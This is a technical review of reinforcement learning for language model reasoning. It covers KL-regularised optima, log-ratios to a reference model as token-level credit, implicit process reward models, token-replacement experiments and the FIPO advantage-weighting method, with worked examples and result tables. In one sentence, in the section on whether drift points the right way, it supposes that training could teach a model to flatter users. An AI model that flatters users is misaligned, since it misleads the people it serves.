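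The weights lead to π* only if the right policy generated the data. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighted imitation fits the sampler's probabilities multiplied by the weights. If the samples come from π_ref, the weights must be proportional to e^(r/β) within each prompt to reach π*. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the fitted policy for that prompt, but using the raw reward as the weight does. In the three-response example, it would put all the probability on response 2.

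*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) departs from this condition. It trains a language model to ask clarifying questions by imitating candidate questions with weights e^(Â/β), where Â is standardised as in GRPO. Zhang, Bao and colleagues describe β as the strength of a KL penalty towards the reference policy, but a separate language model wrote the candidates. By Shu and colleagues' rule, the training therefore fits a reweighted version of that model's questions. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives each group of questions a different effective β. The trained model still obtained missing information on more than 88% of vague queries.

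Reweighting also cannot add responses missing from the data. Shu and colleagues show that the best policy restricted to the stored responses falls short of the optimum by β log(1/m), where m is the total probability of those responses under π*. If the stored data lacked response 2, m would be 0.462 and the shortfall would be 0.77, regardless of the number of training passes.

With suitable data, training with a KL penalty and training with exponential weights solve the same problem. Computing a drift weight reverses the calculation, starting from drift that has already occurred.

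### Progress Advantage: scoring an agent by its log-ratios

If a finished model is close to the optimum, its log-ratios to the reference should show which of its actions were good. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score language model agents, which take many steps with tools or users before a task succeeds or fails. The paper calls the log-ratio the "progress advantage". Computing it requires no further training, only two published versions of a model, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version.

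When a model acts as an agent, tool outputs and user replies are partly random, so the log-ratios of a whole trajectory, multiplied by β, no longer add up to its reward minus the baseline. Oh et al. prove that each log-ratio, multiplied by β, still equals the advantage of its action, because the advantage averages over what may happen next.

In the first test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and the method chose one attempt. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

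| Benchmark | Average attempt | Single attempt without random sampling | Chosen by progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tool calls | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Online shopping | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| General tool use | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline customer service | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 54.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

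The best competing scorer averaged 55.8. For Gemma4-4B, progress advantage averaged 38.8, compared with 33.1 for the average attempt. But the gains over a single attempt without random sampling came entirely from the shopping and airline service benchmarks, and neither model beat that attempt on the other two.

The researchers also used the scores to predict whether an attempt had succeeded, measuring accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Across four models, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, did worse than the scores for three of the four models on the airline tasks but better for three of the four on the retail tasks. A third test was to find the step where a group of agents made its decisive error. On one of the two datasets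 used, progress advantage came close to a method trained for that purpose.

These results depend on how the token scores are combined. Averaging the token scores within each step and then taking the lowest step score worked well for choosing attempts, while taking the highest token score in each step and then averaging across steps worked better for predicting success. The main results use the best combination for each task, although Oh and colleagues report that a single combination also beat the other scorers.

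They also tested the choice of reference by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves on two puzzle games. On Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, scoring against the true starting model picked a successful attempt out of 128 for all 64 puzzles. Scoring against the earlier base version improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. On FrozenLake, where one move in five doesn't go as intended, even scoring against the true starting model fell far short of always picking the best available attempt. Most developers do not publish the exact model from which RL began, so the benchmark results may understate what a correct reference could do.

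The larger uncertainty is whether published models are near the optimum. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this assumption. They argue that it also applies to methods without a KL penalty, such as DAPO, because clipping limits drift. But their proof assumes that clipping keeps every token's ratio to π_ref close to 1. DAPO clips the ratio to π_old, which is updated with every batch, so drift from π_ref can accumulate throughout a run. Even if the KL divergence from π_ref stayed small, the policy would not necessarily be optimal.

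At the optimum, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no outside randomness, all correct responses to a problem should have the same total log-ratio, whatever their length. *LaSeR* (2025) plots this total for 32 solutions by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to one competition problem, with Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the reference. The total grew as each solution got longer, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. This pattern does not fit the optimum. It also makes the total misleading as a score, because wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones. Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length but does not restore the identity.

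### When training checks only the total

Other methods train a separate model so that its log-ratios serve as scores. An implicit process reward model starts as a copy of π_ref and learns from whole responses labelled correct or incorrect. Its training objective is to make β times the sum of its log-ratios over a response predict that response's label. The trainer then scores each token by its log-ratio, so nobody has to label individual steps.

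Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that this training barely constrains the token scores. If the scores of a correct three-token response must sum to 3, then 1, 1 and 1 fit as well as 6, −4 and 1. The model may therefore give high scores to formatting or other features that happen to accompany success. This could not happen if the total were correct for every possible response, because the probabilities of whole responses determine those of their tokens, but real training data contain only a few responses per prompt.

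Their remedy, called IPVRM, trains the score at every point in the response. For the first t tokens, the score is

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where π_φ is the reward model. Training pushes this score up at every point of a correct response and down at every point of an incorrect one. A correct first half that leads to a wrong answer also gets a low target, but other responses with similar beginnings succeed, so on average the score reflects the chance of success from that point. The score for a single token is still β times its own log-ratio. Only the training behind it has changed.

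The table compares the two kinds of reward model. The first two results columns give accuracy when the model chooses among 4, 16 or 64 answers to mathematics problems. The last two give F1 for finding the first wrong step, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Base model | Choosing answers, implicit | Choosing answers, IPVRM | Finding errors, implicit | Finding errors, IPVRM |
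|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

For three of the four models, the two methods are almost equally good at choosing whole answers, but IPVRM is clearly better at finding errors. This fits the objection that a total can be reliable even when its parts are not. However, the error-finding test used solutions in a different format from the training data, so some of the difference may come from IPVRM adapting better to new formats.

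The weakness also affected RL training. With Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 14.5% when its only reward came from a program that checked the answer. Adding token scores from the older implicit model lowered this to 13.3%, while adding IPVRM's scores instead raised it to 16.3%.

The objection concerns separately trained reward models, but RL with a reward for the final answer also doesn't determine how credit is divided among the tokens in each response. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proposes a minimum check for any log-ratio used as token credit: its average over a response should separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Passing this check is not enough, as the near-equal results for choosing answers in the table illustrate.

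### What a log-ratio means during training

Before training reaches the optimum, a log-ratio reflects the updates made so far, including those due to chance. Suppose openings A and B both lead to a correct answer half the time, but in one batch three of four responses with A are correct and only one of four with B. GRPO makes A more likely and B less likely. A's log-ratio is now positive and B's is negative, although both openings have a true advantage of zero. Updates for other prompts also change these log-ratios.

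*Se-DPO* (2026), a paper on training from preference pairs, argues that a large log-ratio is less informative at positions where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, because small changes in the policy can then cause large changes in the ratio.

The identity can hold in the middle of a run if each update is exact. Policy mirror descent, a theoretical model of RL, solves the penalised problem repeatedly, with π_old in place of π_ref and a coefficient τ in place of β. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, give the log-ratio after one exact step as r/τ − log Z, where Z is now an average over π_old. Zhang shows that log Z equals the average reward divided by τ plus a KL divergence, so

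$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\tau}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{new}}],$$

where r̄ is the average reward under π_old. The log-ratio is thus a scaled advantage plus a constant for the prompt.

Another step from the optimum in the three-response example, with τ = 1, confirms this. The average reward is 0.538, so the advantages are −0.538, 0.462 and −0.538. The new log-ratios to π_old are −0.655, 0.345 and −0.655, each 0.117 lower than the advantage. The log-ratios to π_ref are now −1.070, 0.930 and −1.070, the same as at the optimum for β = 0.5. So after a series of exact steps, drift from the starting model is also a scaled advantage, but for a smaller β.

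Exact steps can also be defined token by token, with slightly different results. Zhang shows that a token's log-ratio then equals its scaled advantage under π_old minus the KL divergence at that position. This advantage is calculated with π_old generating the rest of the response, whereas the optimum for whole responses also accounts for improvements in later tokens. In the example with two openings, a token-level step raises A's probability from 50% to 62.2%, and a whole-response step raises it to 63.4%.

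Practical training departs further from an exact step. The method used for the Kimi models, which Xu and colleagues analyse, fits the log-ratio to (r − r̄)/τ without the constant that would make the probabilities sum to 1, so the policy cannot match this target exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that the result is equivalent to adding a second penalty on large probability changes. If 10% of responses are correct and τ = 0.1, an exact step would raise accuracy to 99.96%, and the Kimi version to about 75%. The smaller step is useful because estimates of Z from a few responses are unreliable.

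Repeating inexact steps does not reliably bring the policy closer to the ideal. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) added further stages to advantage-weighted regression in simulated locomotion tasks, with each stage anchored to the policy from the previous one. The extra stages helped on one dataset but made the policy collapse on two others where a single stage had worked.

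FIPO's weight uses log-ratios to π_old, so the mirror-descent identity is more relevant to it than the one for π_ref. But FIPO computes these log-ratios between gradient steps on a batch, before the policy has reached the optimum of any penalised problem. For a whole response, even an exact log-ratio would add no information beyond the advantage it came from. It could add information only about single tokens, by combining evidence from many responses. For example, opening A has a positive log-ratio even in a response that fails.

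## What signed probability changes reveal about trained reasoning models

During training, a log-ratio may reflect chance or updates made for other prompts. After a successful run, researchers can compare the finished model with its starting point and test which changes improved its answers. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team published two such analyses in March 2026. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much RL changes a model's token probabilities. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Kexin Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the direction of a change is more informative than its size. FIPO builds on both papers' findings.

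### How much RL changes

Meng and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RL models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, which uses GRPO. Each RL model answered the AIME 2024 problems 32 times. At every position in these answers, they gave the base model and the RL model the same preceding text and measured the JS divergence between their next-token distributions. This divergence is the same in both directions and cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

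The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. The researchers compared only the most likely tokens in each distribution, which together held 70% of the probability. A position therefore counted as unchanged if both models gave the same token at least 70%, even if the probabilities of other tokens changed. But changes were also sparse when the researchers used estimates of the full distributions.

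A KL penalty can't explain this sparsity, because DAPO doesn't use one. In two DAPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the upper clipping limit from 1.28 to 1.2 reduced the number of positions that changed but made the largest changes larger.

Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than RL did, and the changes occurred throughout the response. For this comparison, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The supervised model was imitating another model's writing, so the difference may come partly from the training text. Still, the result fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL drifts less than supervised training.

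Where RL changed a distribution, it mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the DAPO model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% under the base model.

### Replacing a few tokens

To test whether these few changes mattered, Meng and colleagues had two models write each response together. One wrote most of the text, and the other supplied the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives results for AIME 2024 and counts only replacements that changed the token.

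| RL model | Main writer | Source of replacements | Tokens changed per response | Main writer's accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with replacements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | RL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | Above 25 |
| SimpleRL | RL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 | Below 8.3 |
| DAPO | Base | RL | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | Above 44 |
| DAPO | RL | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | Below 8.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so the gain did not depend on one decisive token.

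A small number of replacements can still redirect a whole response, because each new token becomes part of the text that the base model continues. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. They used the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, compared with 6,504 for the RL model. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4%, so the replacements brought most of the RL model's accuracy gain without its full loss of diversity.

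Every combined response began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. When the base model also used its own most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy rose only to 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain came from the RL model's particular choices rather than from reduced randomness at those positions. Those choices also depended on context. The RL model often wrote "Wait", but a fixed rule that inserted the word after certain formulas lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%.

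*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing 1% to 4% of tokens reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly. This follows almost automatically from the method, because both models always chose their most likely token, and replacing the base model's choice wherever they disagreed recreated the RL model's response. In a more informative control, random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did not improve on the base model.

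### Direction compared with size

Kexin Huang and colleagues used token replacement to compare ways of choosing positions. Their log-ratio compares the finished RL model with the base model, so it measures drift over the whole run. The procedure repeats four steps until the response ends:

1. The base model samples a token.
2. A criterion determines whether to replace it.
3. If the criterion fires, the RL model samples a token to take its place.
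4. The chosen token joins the text, and the base model continues.

The entropy criterion selects positions where the base model's entropy is high. The KL criterion selects positions where the two models' distributions differ most, measured by the average of the KL divergences in both directions. The signed criterion selects sampled tokens whose log-ratio is below a negative threshold. With a threshold of −0.5, for example, it replaces tokens to which the RL model assigns less than 61% of the probability that the base model does.

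The AIME 2024 experiments used three RL models, DAPO-32B, ORZ-32B (trained with PPO) and UniReason-14B (trained with GRPO). With every criterion, replacing between 5% and 30% of tokens raised the base model to about the RL model's accuracy. The signed criterion needed the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by KL and then entropy. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly. With the signed criterion, replacing 8.8% of tokens in the DAPO experiment gave 52.0% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for DAPO-32B alone. In the UniReason experiment, replacing 5.4% gave 53.7%, compared with 54.6% for UniReason-14B alone.

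Besides showing direction, the signed criterion has the advantage of accounting for which token the base model sampled. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" 0.4, while the RL model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average KL is 0.36 whichever token the base model samples, so the KL criterion replaces either token. The log-ratio is −1.10 for "So" and +0.69 for "Wait", so the signed criterion replaces only "So".

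| Criterion | Tokens replaced | Replacements that change the token | Final probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 100% | 56% | 0.80 |
| Signed log-ratio | 60% | 48% | 0.88 |

The signed criterion makes far fewer replacements here, but only slightly fewer that change the text. It also makes "Wait" more likely than under the RL model, because it keeps every "Wait" that the base model samples. Some of its efficiency may therefore come from not redrawing tokens that the RL model already favours. Whether unchanged tokens count as replacements makes a practical difference. In the DAPO test by Meng and colleagues, which used JS divergence, 11.9% of tokens were replaced, but only 7.8% changed.

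Kexin Huang and colleagues also use histograms to argue that the direction of a probability change matters. Entropy and KL had nearly the same distribution in text by either model, but the log-ratios of the RL model's token probabilities to the base model's were skewed towards positive values in the RL model's text and negative values in the base model's. This is weak evidence that the log-ratio can be used to identify good reasoning, because the same skew would appear even if training had made the model worse. The log-ratio averages to a KL divergence, which is never negative, over the RL model's own tokens, and to minus a KL divergence over the base model's.

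### Extending the change at test time

If the log-ratio points from the base model towards better reasoning, moving further in that direction might improve the RL model without more training. Kexin Huang and colleagues define an extrapolated policy,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{extra}}(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where γ sets how far to go. With γ = 0.1, the probability of "Wait" in the example rises from 0.80 to 0.83. They applied this policy only where the signed criterion fired, since most positions had hardly changed and did not need correction.

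They tried five thresholds for each model, with γ at 0.05 and 0.1. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent.

| Model | RL model alone | Ordinary replacement, average of 5 settings | Extrapolation, average of 10 settings | Extrapolation, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| ORZ-32B | 46.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| UniReason-14B | 54.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

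The paper's headline results come from the best settings, which the researchers chose on the same 30 problems. On average, extrapolation beat ordinary replacement for all three models, but it beat the unassisted RL model only for DAPO-32B. In a separate test, DAPO-32B wrote the response and the researchers extrapolated at 5.2% of positions, which raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%.

They also prove that some positive γ improves the expected reward in a simplified model of training. In this model, each possible response has its own adjustable score, and every update raises that score in proportion to the response's true advantage. The total change then ranks responses by reward, so a small further step in the same direction increases the expected reward. If the policy is at the KL-regularised optimum for β, applying the extra step to whole responses gives the optimum for β/(1 + γ). Both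 arguments assume that past changes followed the true advantage, which may not hold in real training.

### More weight for unlikely tokens

The second application changes training itself. Final log-ratios are not available during training, so Kexin Huang and colleagues looked for a substitute. Tokens with the largest positive log-ratios tended to have low probabilities in both models. They therefore multiplied each DAPO advantage by

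$$1+\alpha\big(1-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)\big).$$

With α = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 1.198 and one with probability 0.99 gets 1.002. The weight uses the token's probability rather than a log-ratio, so it is not a drift weight, and it has an effect from the first update on a batch.

The link to log-ratios is partly arithmetic. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.105 in log-probability, so only tokens that start out unlikely can have large positive log-ratios. This doesn't show that most unlikely tokens are useful. A separate experiment gives better support for keeping them in training. Performance fell substantially when the researchers stopped the model from sampling its least likely tokens, even when they cut off only the last 5% of probability.

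Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, recommend the opposite weighting, which gives unlikely tokens less weight. The size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so unlikely tokens already have much more influence than likely ones. Reducing their weight improved GRPO on logic puzzles and mathematics. Kexin Huang and colleagues compared both weightings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over three mathematics benchmarks.

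| Training | Accuracy (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| More weight on unlikely tokens | 43.8 | 62.3 |
| Less weight on unlikely tokens | 43.1 | 53.6 |

Both weightings raised average accuracy, and the difference between them is small. Meng and colleagues reported that three ordinary DAPO runs on the same base model varied by 1.35 points. The difference in pass@16 is larger, but the run that reduced the weight of unlikely tokens also used a smaller upper clipping limit, which restricts exploration. Extra weight on unlikely tokens raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B-Base from 44.3% to 46.8%.

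Each approach may be useful under different conditions. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, a 2026 paper on credit for single tokens, earlier research has found that rare tokens keep different lines of reasoning available but can also destabilise training. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) adds that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient while the policy is close to π_old. As the policy moves away from π_old, clipping removes many of those gradients, and likely tokens dominate instead.

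### Does drift point the right way during training?

The replacement experiments compare a finished, successful model with its base. A drift weight has to use an unfinished model, and it may compare that model with a rollout policy from only a few updates earlier. The finished model's success also does not show that each change made in training was useful. If training had taught a model to flatter users, its tokens would presumably transfer flattery to the base model in the same way.

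Yang and colleagues measured how token probabilities changed after a single training step. A positive advantage should make a token more likely, but among such tokens with a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely. Large gradients from unlikely tokens had pushed many of them the wrong way. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens corrected many of these errors and improved the trained models, which suggests that much of the movement was interference rather than useful evidence from other responses.

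Which positions change most also varies during a run. Meng and colleagues used the final model's responses to compare checkpoints from a DAPO run. The set of high-divergence positions became more like the final set only gradually, then sharply near the end. A large change at a position early in training therefore does not reliably predict that it will be among the most changed at the end.

Another experiment weighted tokens by their drift from π_old. One version raised the weight by up to 15% for tokens whose probabilities had changed most, and the other lowered it by up to 15% for the same tokens. These opposite weightings helped about equally, reaching 45.1% and 44.9% accuracy respectively, compared with 42.5% for DAPO, averaged over three runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both used the k3 estimate, which ignores the sign of the log-ratio, so the experiment does not show whether the direction of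 a probability change matters.

The evidence for consistent drift is better over longer periods. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked token probabilities in a fixed set of responses across many checkpoints. Most log-probabilities changed almost linearly with training steps, with R² values concentrated near 0.8. Extrapolating the models' outputs from two checkpoints raised the average score on four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7%. Earlier drift can therefore help predict useful later changes, at least when researchers measure it over many updates.

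But consistent drift can accompany worse performance. When Wang and colleagues used ten times the usual learning rate, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by roughly 30%, while the model's weights still changed almost linearly.

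## FIPO: how future drift becomes a weight on the advantage

Wang and colleagues measured regular drift that built up over many updates. Future-KL Influenced Policy Optimization (FIPO) uses drift over a much shorter period, at most seven updates in its main run, to set how strongly each token is trained. It keeps DAPO's training recipe, which has no KL penalty, and multiplies each token's advantage by a positive weight based on this drift. Qwen Pilot (2026) announced the method on 20 March 2026 as a way to give tokens separate advantages without training a critic.

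FIPO avoids a critic because a critic makes training more complex and can make results harder to interpret. Several strong PPO-based methods pretrain their critic using a model already trained on long chains of thought, so their gains may come from the algorithm or from the critic's prior knowledge. FIPO starts from a base model and computes its advantage weights from log-probabilities that the trainer already needs for the ratio ρ.

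In a talk on *FIPO*, Shuo Yang, one of its two core contributors, described errors that show why giving parts of a response separate advantages could help. The team examined responses from RL training that started from Qwen2.5-32B. In nearly 3% of them, the model reached a correct result, reconsidered it and changed it to a wrong one. The model successfully corrected itself in only about 1%. When a response ends in such a mistake, GRPO assigns the same negative advantage to the correct derivation and to the harmful reconsideration after it.

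### From log-ratios to a future sum

FIPO begins with each sampled token's log-ratio to the rollout policy:

$$\Delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The researchers interpret a positive value as a sign that training is reinforcing this step of the reasoning, and a negative value as a sign that training is suppressing it. They consider one log-ratio too local, because a token's importance depends on the text it leads to. They therefore add up the log-ratios from the token to the end of the response:

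$$F_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\Delta_k.$$

F_t is the future-KL, here measured against π_old. Its exponential is the probability of the response from token t onward under the current policy, divided by its probability under the rollout policy. If F_t is positive, recent updates have made this continuation more likely, and FIPO describes the token as a "stable anchor" for the reasoning that follows. If F_t is negative, the continuation has become less likely.

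*FIPO* describes the sum as a sample-based estimate of KL divergence, but the sum's average has the opposite sign. The rollout policy wrote the responses, so the log-ratios average to −KL(π_old‖π_θ), which is never positive. A negative future sum is therefore a normal result of drift and does not by itself indicate poor reasoning. To monitor drift during training, *FIPO* uses the average of the same log-ratios with the sign reversed.

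### Keeping extreme tokens out of the sum

Using this sum without safeguards made training collapse. Around step 70 of an unstable run, the policy moved sharply away from the rollout policy, the gradient norm surged and responses suddenly became much shorter. The share of tokens that triggered dual clipping, an extra limit for failed responses, spiked at the same time.

When a token in a failed response becomes more likely, ordinary clipping keeps its gradient because the probability has moved in the wrong direction. The ratio ρ multiplies that gradient and has no upper limit, so dual clipping removes the gradient once ρ exceeds a threshold c, which was 10 in these experiments. A token reaches that threshold if, for example, its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 within one batch.

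Dual clipping limits a token's own gradient but not its effect on the future sums of earlier tokens. A token that has become ten times as likely adds 2.3 to the sum of every earlier token, which multiplies their weights by ten after exponentiation. In a failed response, one such token could make the trainer push down the probabilities of thousands of earlier tokens ten times as hard.

FIPO therefore excludes these tokens from the sum:

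$$F_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}M_k\,\Delta_k,\qquad M_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\rho_k\le c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers justify the mask by the danger from failed responses, but the formula also applies it to successful ones. The mask removes only tokens that have become much more likely. A token that has become a tenth as likely stays in the sum and subtracts 2.3, which shrinks the weights of earlier tokens and so cannot cause the same explosion.

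### How far ahead the sum looks

The next safeguard gives less weight to distant tokens. The researchers argue that the next few tokens depend directly on the current choice, whereas later text depends on many other random choices as well. They discount each later log-ratio by its distance:

$$F_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}M_k\,\Delta_k,\qquad \gamma=2^{-1/\tau}.$$

The half-life τ is the distance at which a log-ratio counts half as much. In the main run it was 32 tokens, so a token 64 positions ahead counts a quarter as much and one 320 positions ahead counts about a thousandth as much.

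Discounting greatly reduces noise. Suppose each token's log-ratio contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 4,000 tokens, the error in an undiscounted sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, so an error of one standard deviation could multiply or divide the weight by about 24. With a half-life of 32 tokens, the standard deviation falls to 0.24 and the factor falls to about 1.3.

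The discounted sum can still be more informative than a single log-ratio. If training has shifted a whole passage in one direction, the shifts add up to about 47 times the average shift per token, while independent errors grow only about fivefold. This benefit disappears if the errors of neighbouring tokens are correlated, which could happen when an update for another prompt changes the probability of a whole phrase.

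Because of discounting, FIPO's weight on each token depends mainly on drift in the tokens soon after it. The researchers describe its credit assignment as long-horizon, but half of the total weight in a long sum falls on the first 32 tokens, perhaps a line or two of mathematics. In a response of 10,000 tokens, changes in the policy's probabilities for the conclusion have almost no effect on the weight given to an early choice of method. The end of the response still affects early tokens through the advantage, which is the same for every token.

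FIPO computes the sum by multiplying blocks of log-ratios by blocks of discount factors. A full table of discounts for a response of 20,480 tokens would have about 420 million entries, so processing it in blocks saves memory. The number of operations still grows with the square of the response length, though FIPO reports only a slight slowdown. Each future sum equals the token's own masked log-ratio plus γ times the next token's future sum, so a simpler method could compute all of them in one pass from the last token to the first.

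### From the sum to the update

FIPO turns the future sum into a multiplier, limits its range and applies it to the advantage:

$$f_t=\mathrm{clip}\big(e^{F_t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}\big),\qquad \tilde A_t=f_t\,\hat A.$$

The exponential is always positive, so the weight can strengthen or weaken an update but not reverse it. Without discounting and clipping, the weight would be an importance weight for the rest of the response. Clipping keeps a large sum from dominating the gradient.

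The weight was limited to a range of 1 to 1.2 in the main run, which trained Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.8 to 1.2 for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a half-life of 32, an average log-ratio of only 0.004 per token (a 0.4% rise in probability), sustained over a long passage, is enough to bring the weight to its upper limit.

The upper limit also reduces the need for the mask. Without the mask, one token with a log-ratio of 2.3 could raise the weights of the roughly 117 tokens before it, but only to the maximum of 1.2.

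The modified advantage then replaces the ordinary one in DAPO's objective, so each token contributes

$$\min\!\big(\rho_t f_t\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon_{-},1+\varepsilon_{+})\,f_t\hat A\big),$$

with DAPO's limits of 0.8 and 1.28 for ρ. This second clip depends only on ρ, whatever the token's FIPO weight.

The token's own drift enters this expression twice, once through ρ and once through the first term of the future sum. On its own, ρ may matter little as a multiplier. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* reports that removing this multiplier from GRPO barely affected stability and only slightly worsened performance, as long as clipping remained. FIPO adds up many small log-ratios, so its factor can be larger than ρ usually is.

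A final safeguard resets the weight to 1 for any token in a failed response whose own ratio exceeds a threshold, which was 10 in the main run and 3 for the smaller model. Under standard dual clipping with c = 10, tokens with ratios above 10 in failed responses already have no gradient, so the reset should have affected training only for the smaller model.

The documentation of ms-swift, an open-source training library, describes a version of *FIPO* with a default threshold of 4. Above that threshold, the weight of a token in a failed response is limited to between 0.8 and 1. The mask for extreme ratios is off unless the user sets c, so the library's default settings do not reproduce the original method.

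### The weights for three tokens

The three-token response from the first section had ratios to π_old of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. No ratio is extreme enough to trigger the mask, and the discount has little effect over three tokens, so the table omits both.

| Token | Log-ratio to π_old | Future sum | Exponential | Weight, clipped to 1–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
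| 3 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Token 1 gets a weight of 1.08 although its own probability has not changed, because token 2 became 1.2 times as likely and token 3 became 0.9 times as likely, and 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Token 3 has no later tokens, so its weight depends only on its own ratio of 0.90, which the lower limit raises to 1.

For a correct response with advantage +1, the modified advantages equal the weights. For a wrong response with advantage −1, they are −1.08, −1.08 and −1.00. Multiplying by ρ gives total factors of 1.08, 1.30 and 0.90 for the correct response, compared with 1.00, 1.20 and 0.90 in DAPO.

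Because the weights are clipped to between 1 and 1.2, FIPO can only strengthen updates. Tokens with a negative future sum keep the same advantage as in DAPO, and tokens with a positive sum have theirs scaled up by up to 20%. Without discounting and clipping, the weights would average 1 over the rollout policy's responses, because they are ratios of probabilities. The lower limit removes values below 1, so the average weight in the main run must be above 1 whenever the policy has drifted. Part of FIPO's effect may therefore come from larger updates overall rather than from dividing credit differently among tokens.

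### Reinforced and suppressed futures

The advantage and the future sum can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases.

| Response | Future | Effect of the weight | Researchers' reason | Effect with a range of 1–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Reinforced | Stronger push up | The token anchors reasoning that training favours | Stronger push up |
| Successful | Suppressed | Weaker push up | A harmful token may occur in a successful response | Unchanged |
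| Failed | Reinforced | Stronger push down | The token may have started an error | Stronger push down |
| Failed | Suppressed | Weaker push down | A good token may occur in a failed response | Unchanged |

The two reasons for weakening an update did not apply in the main run, because its weights could not fall below 1.

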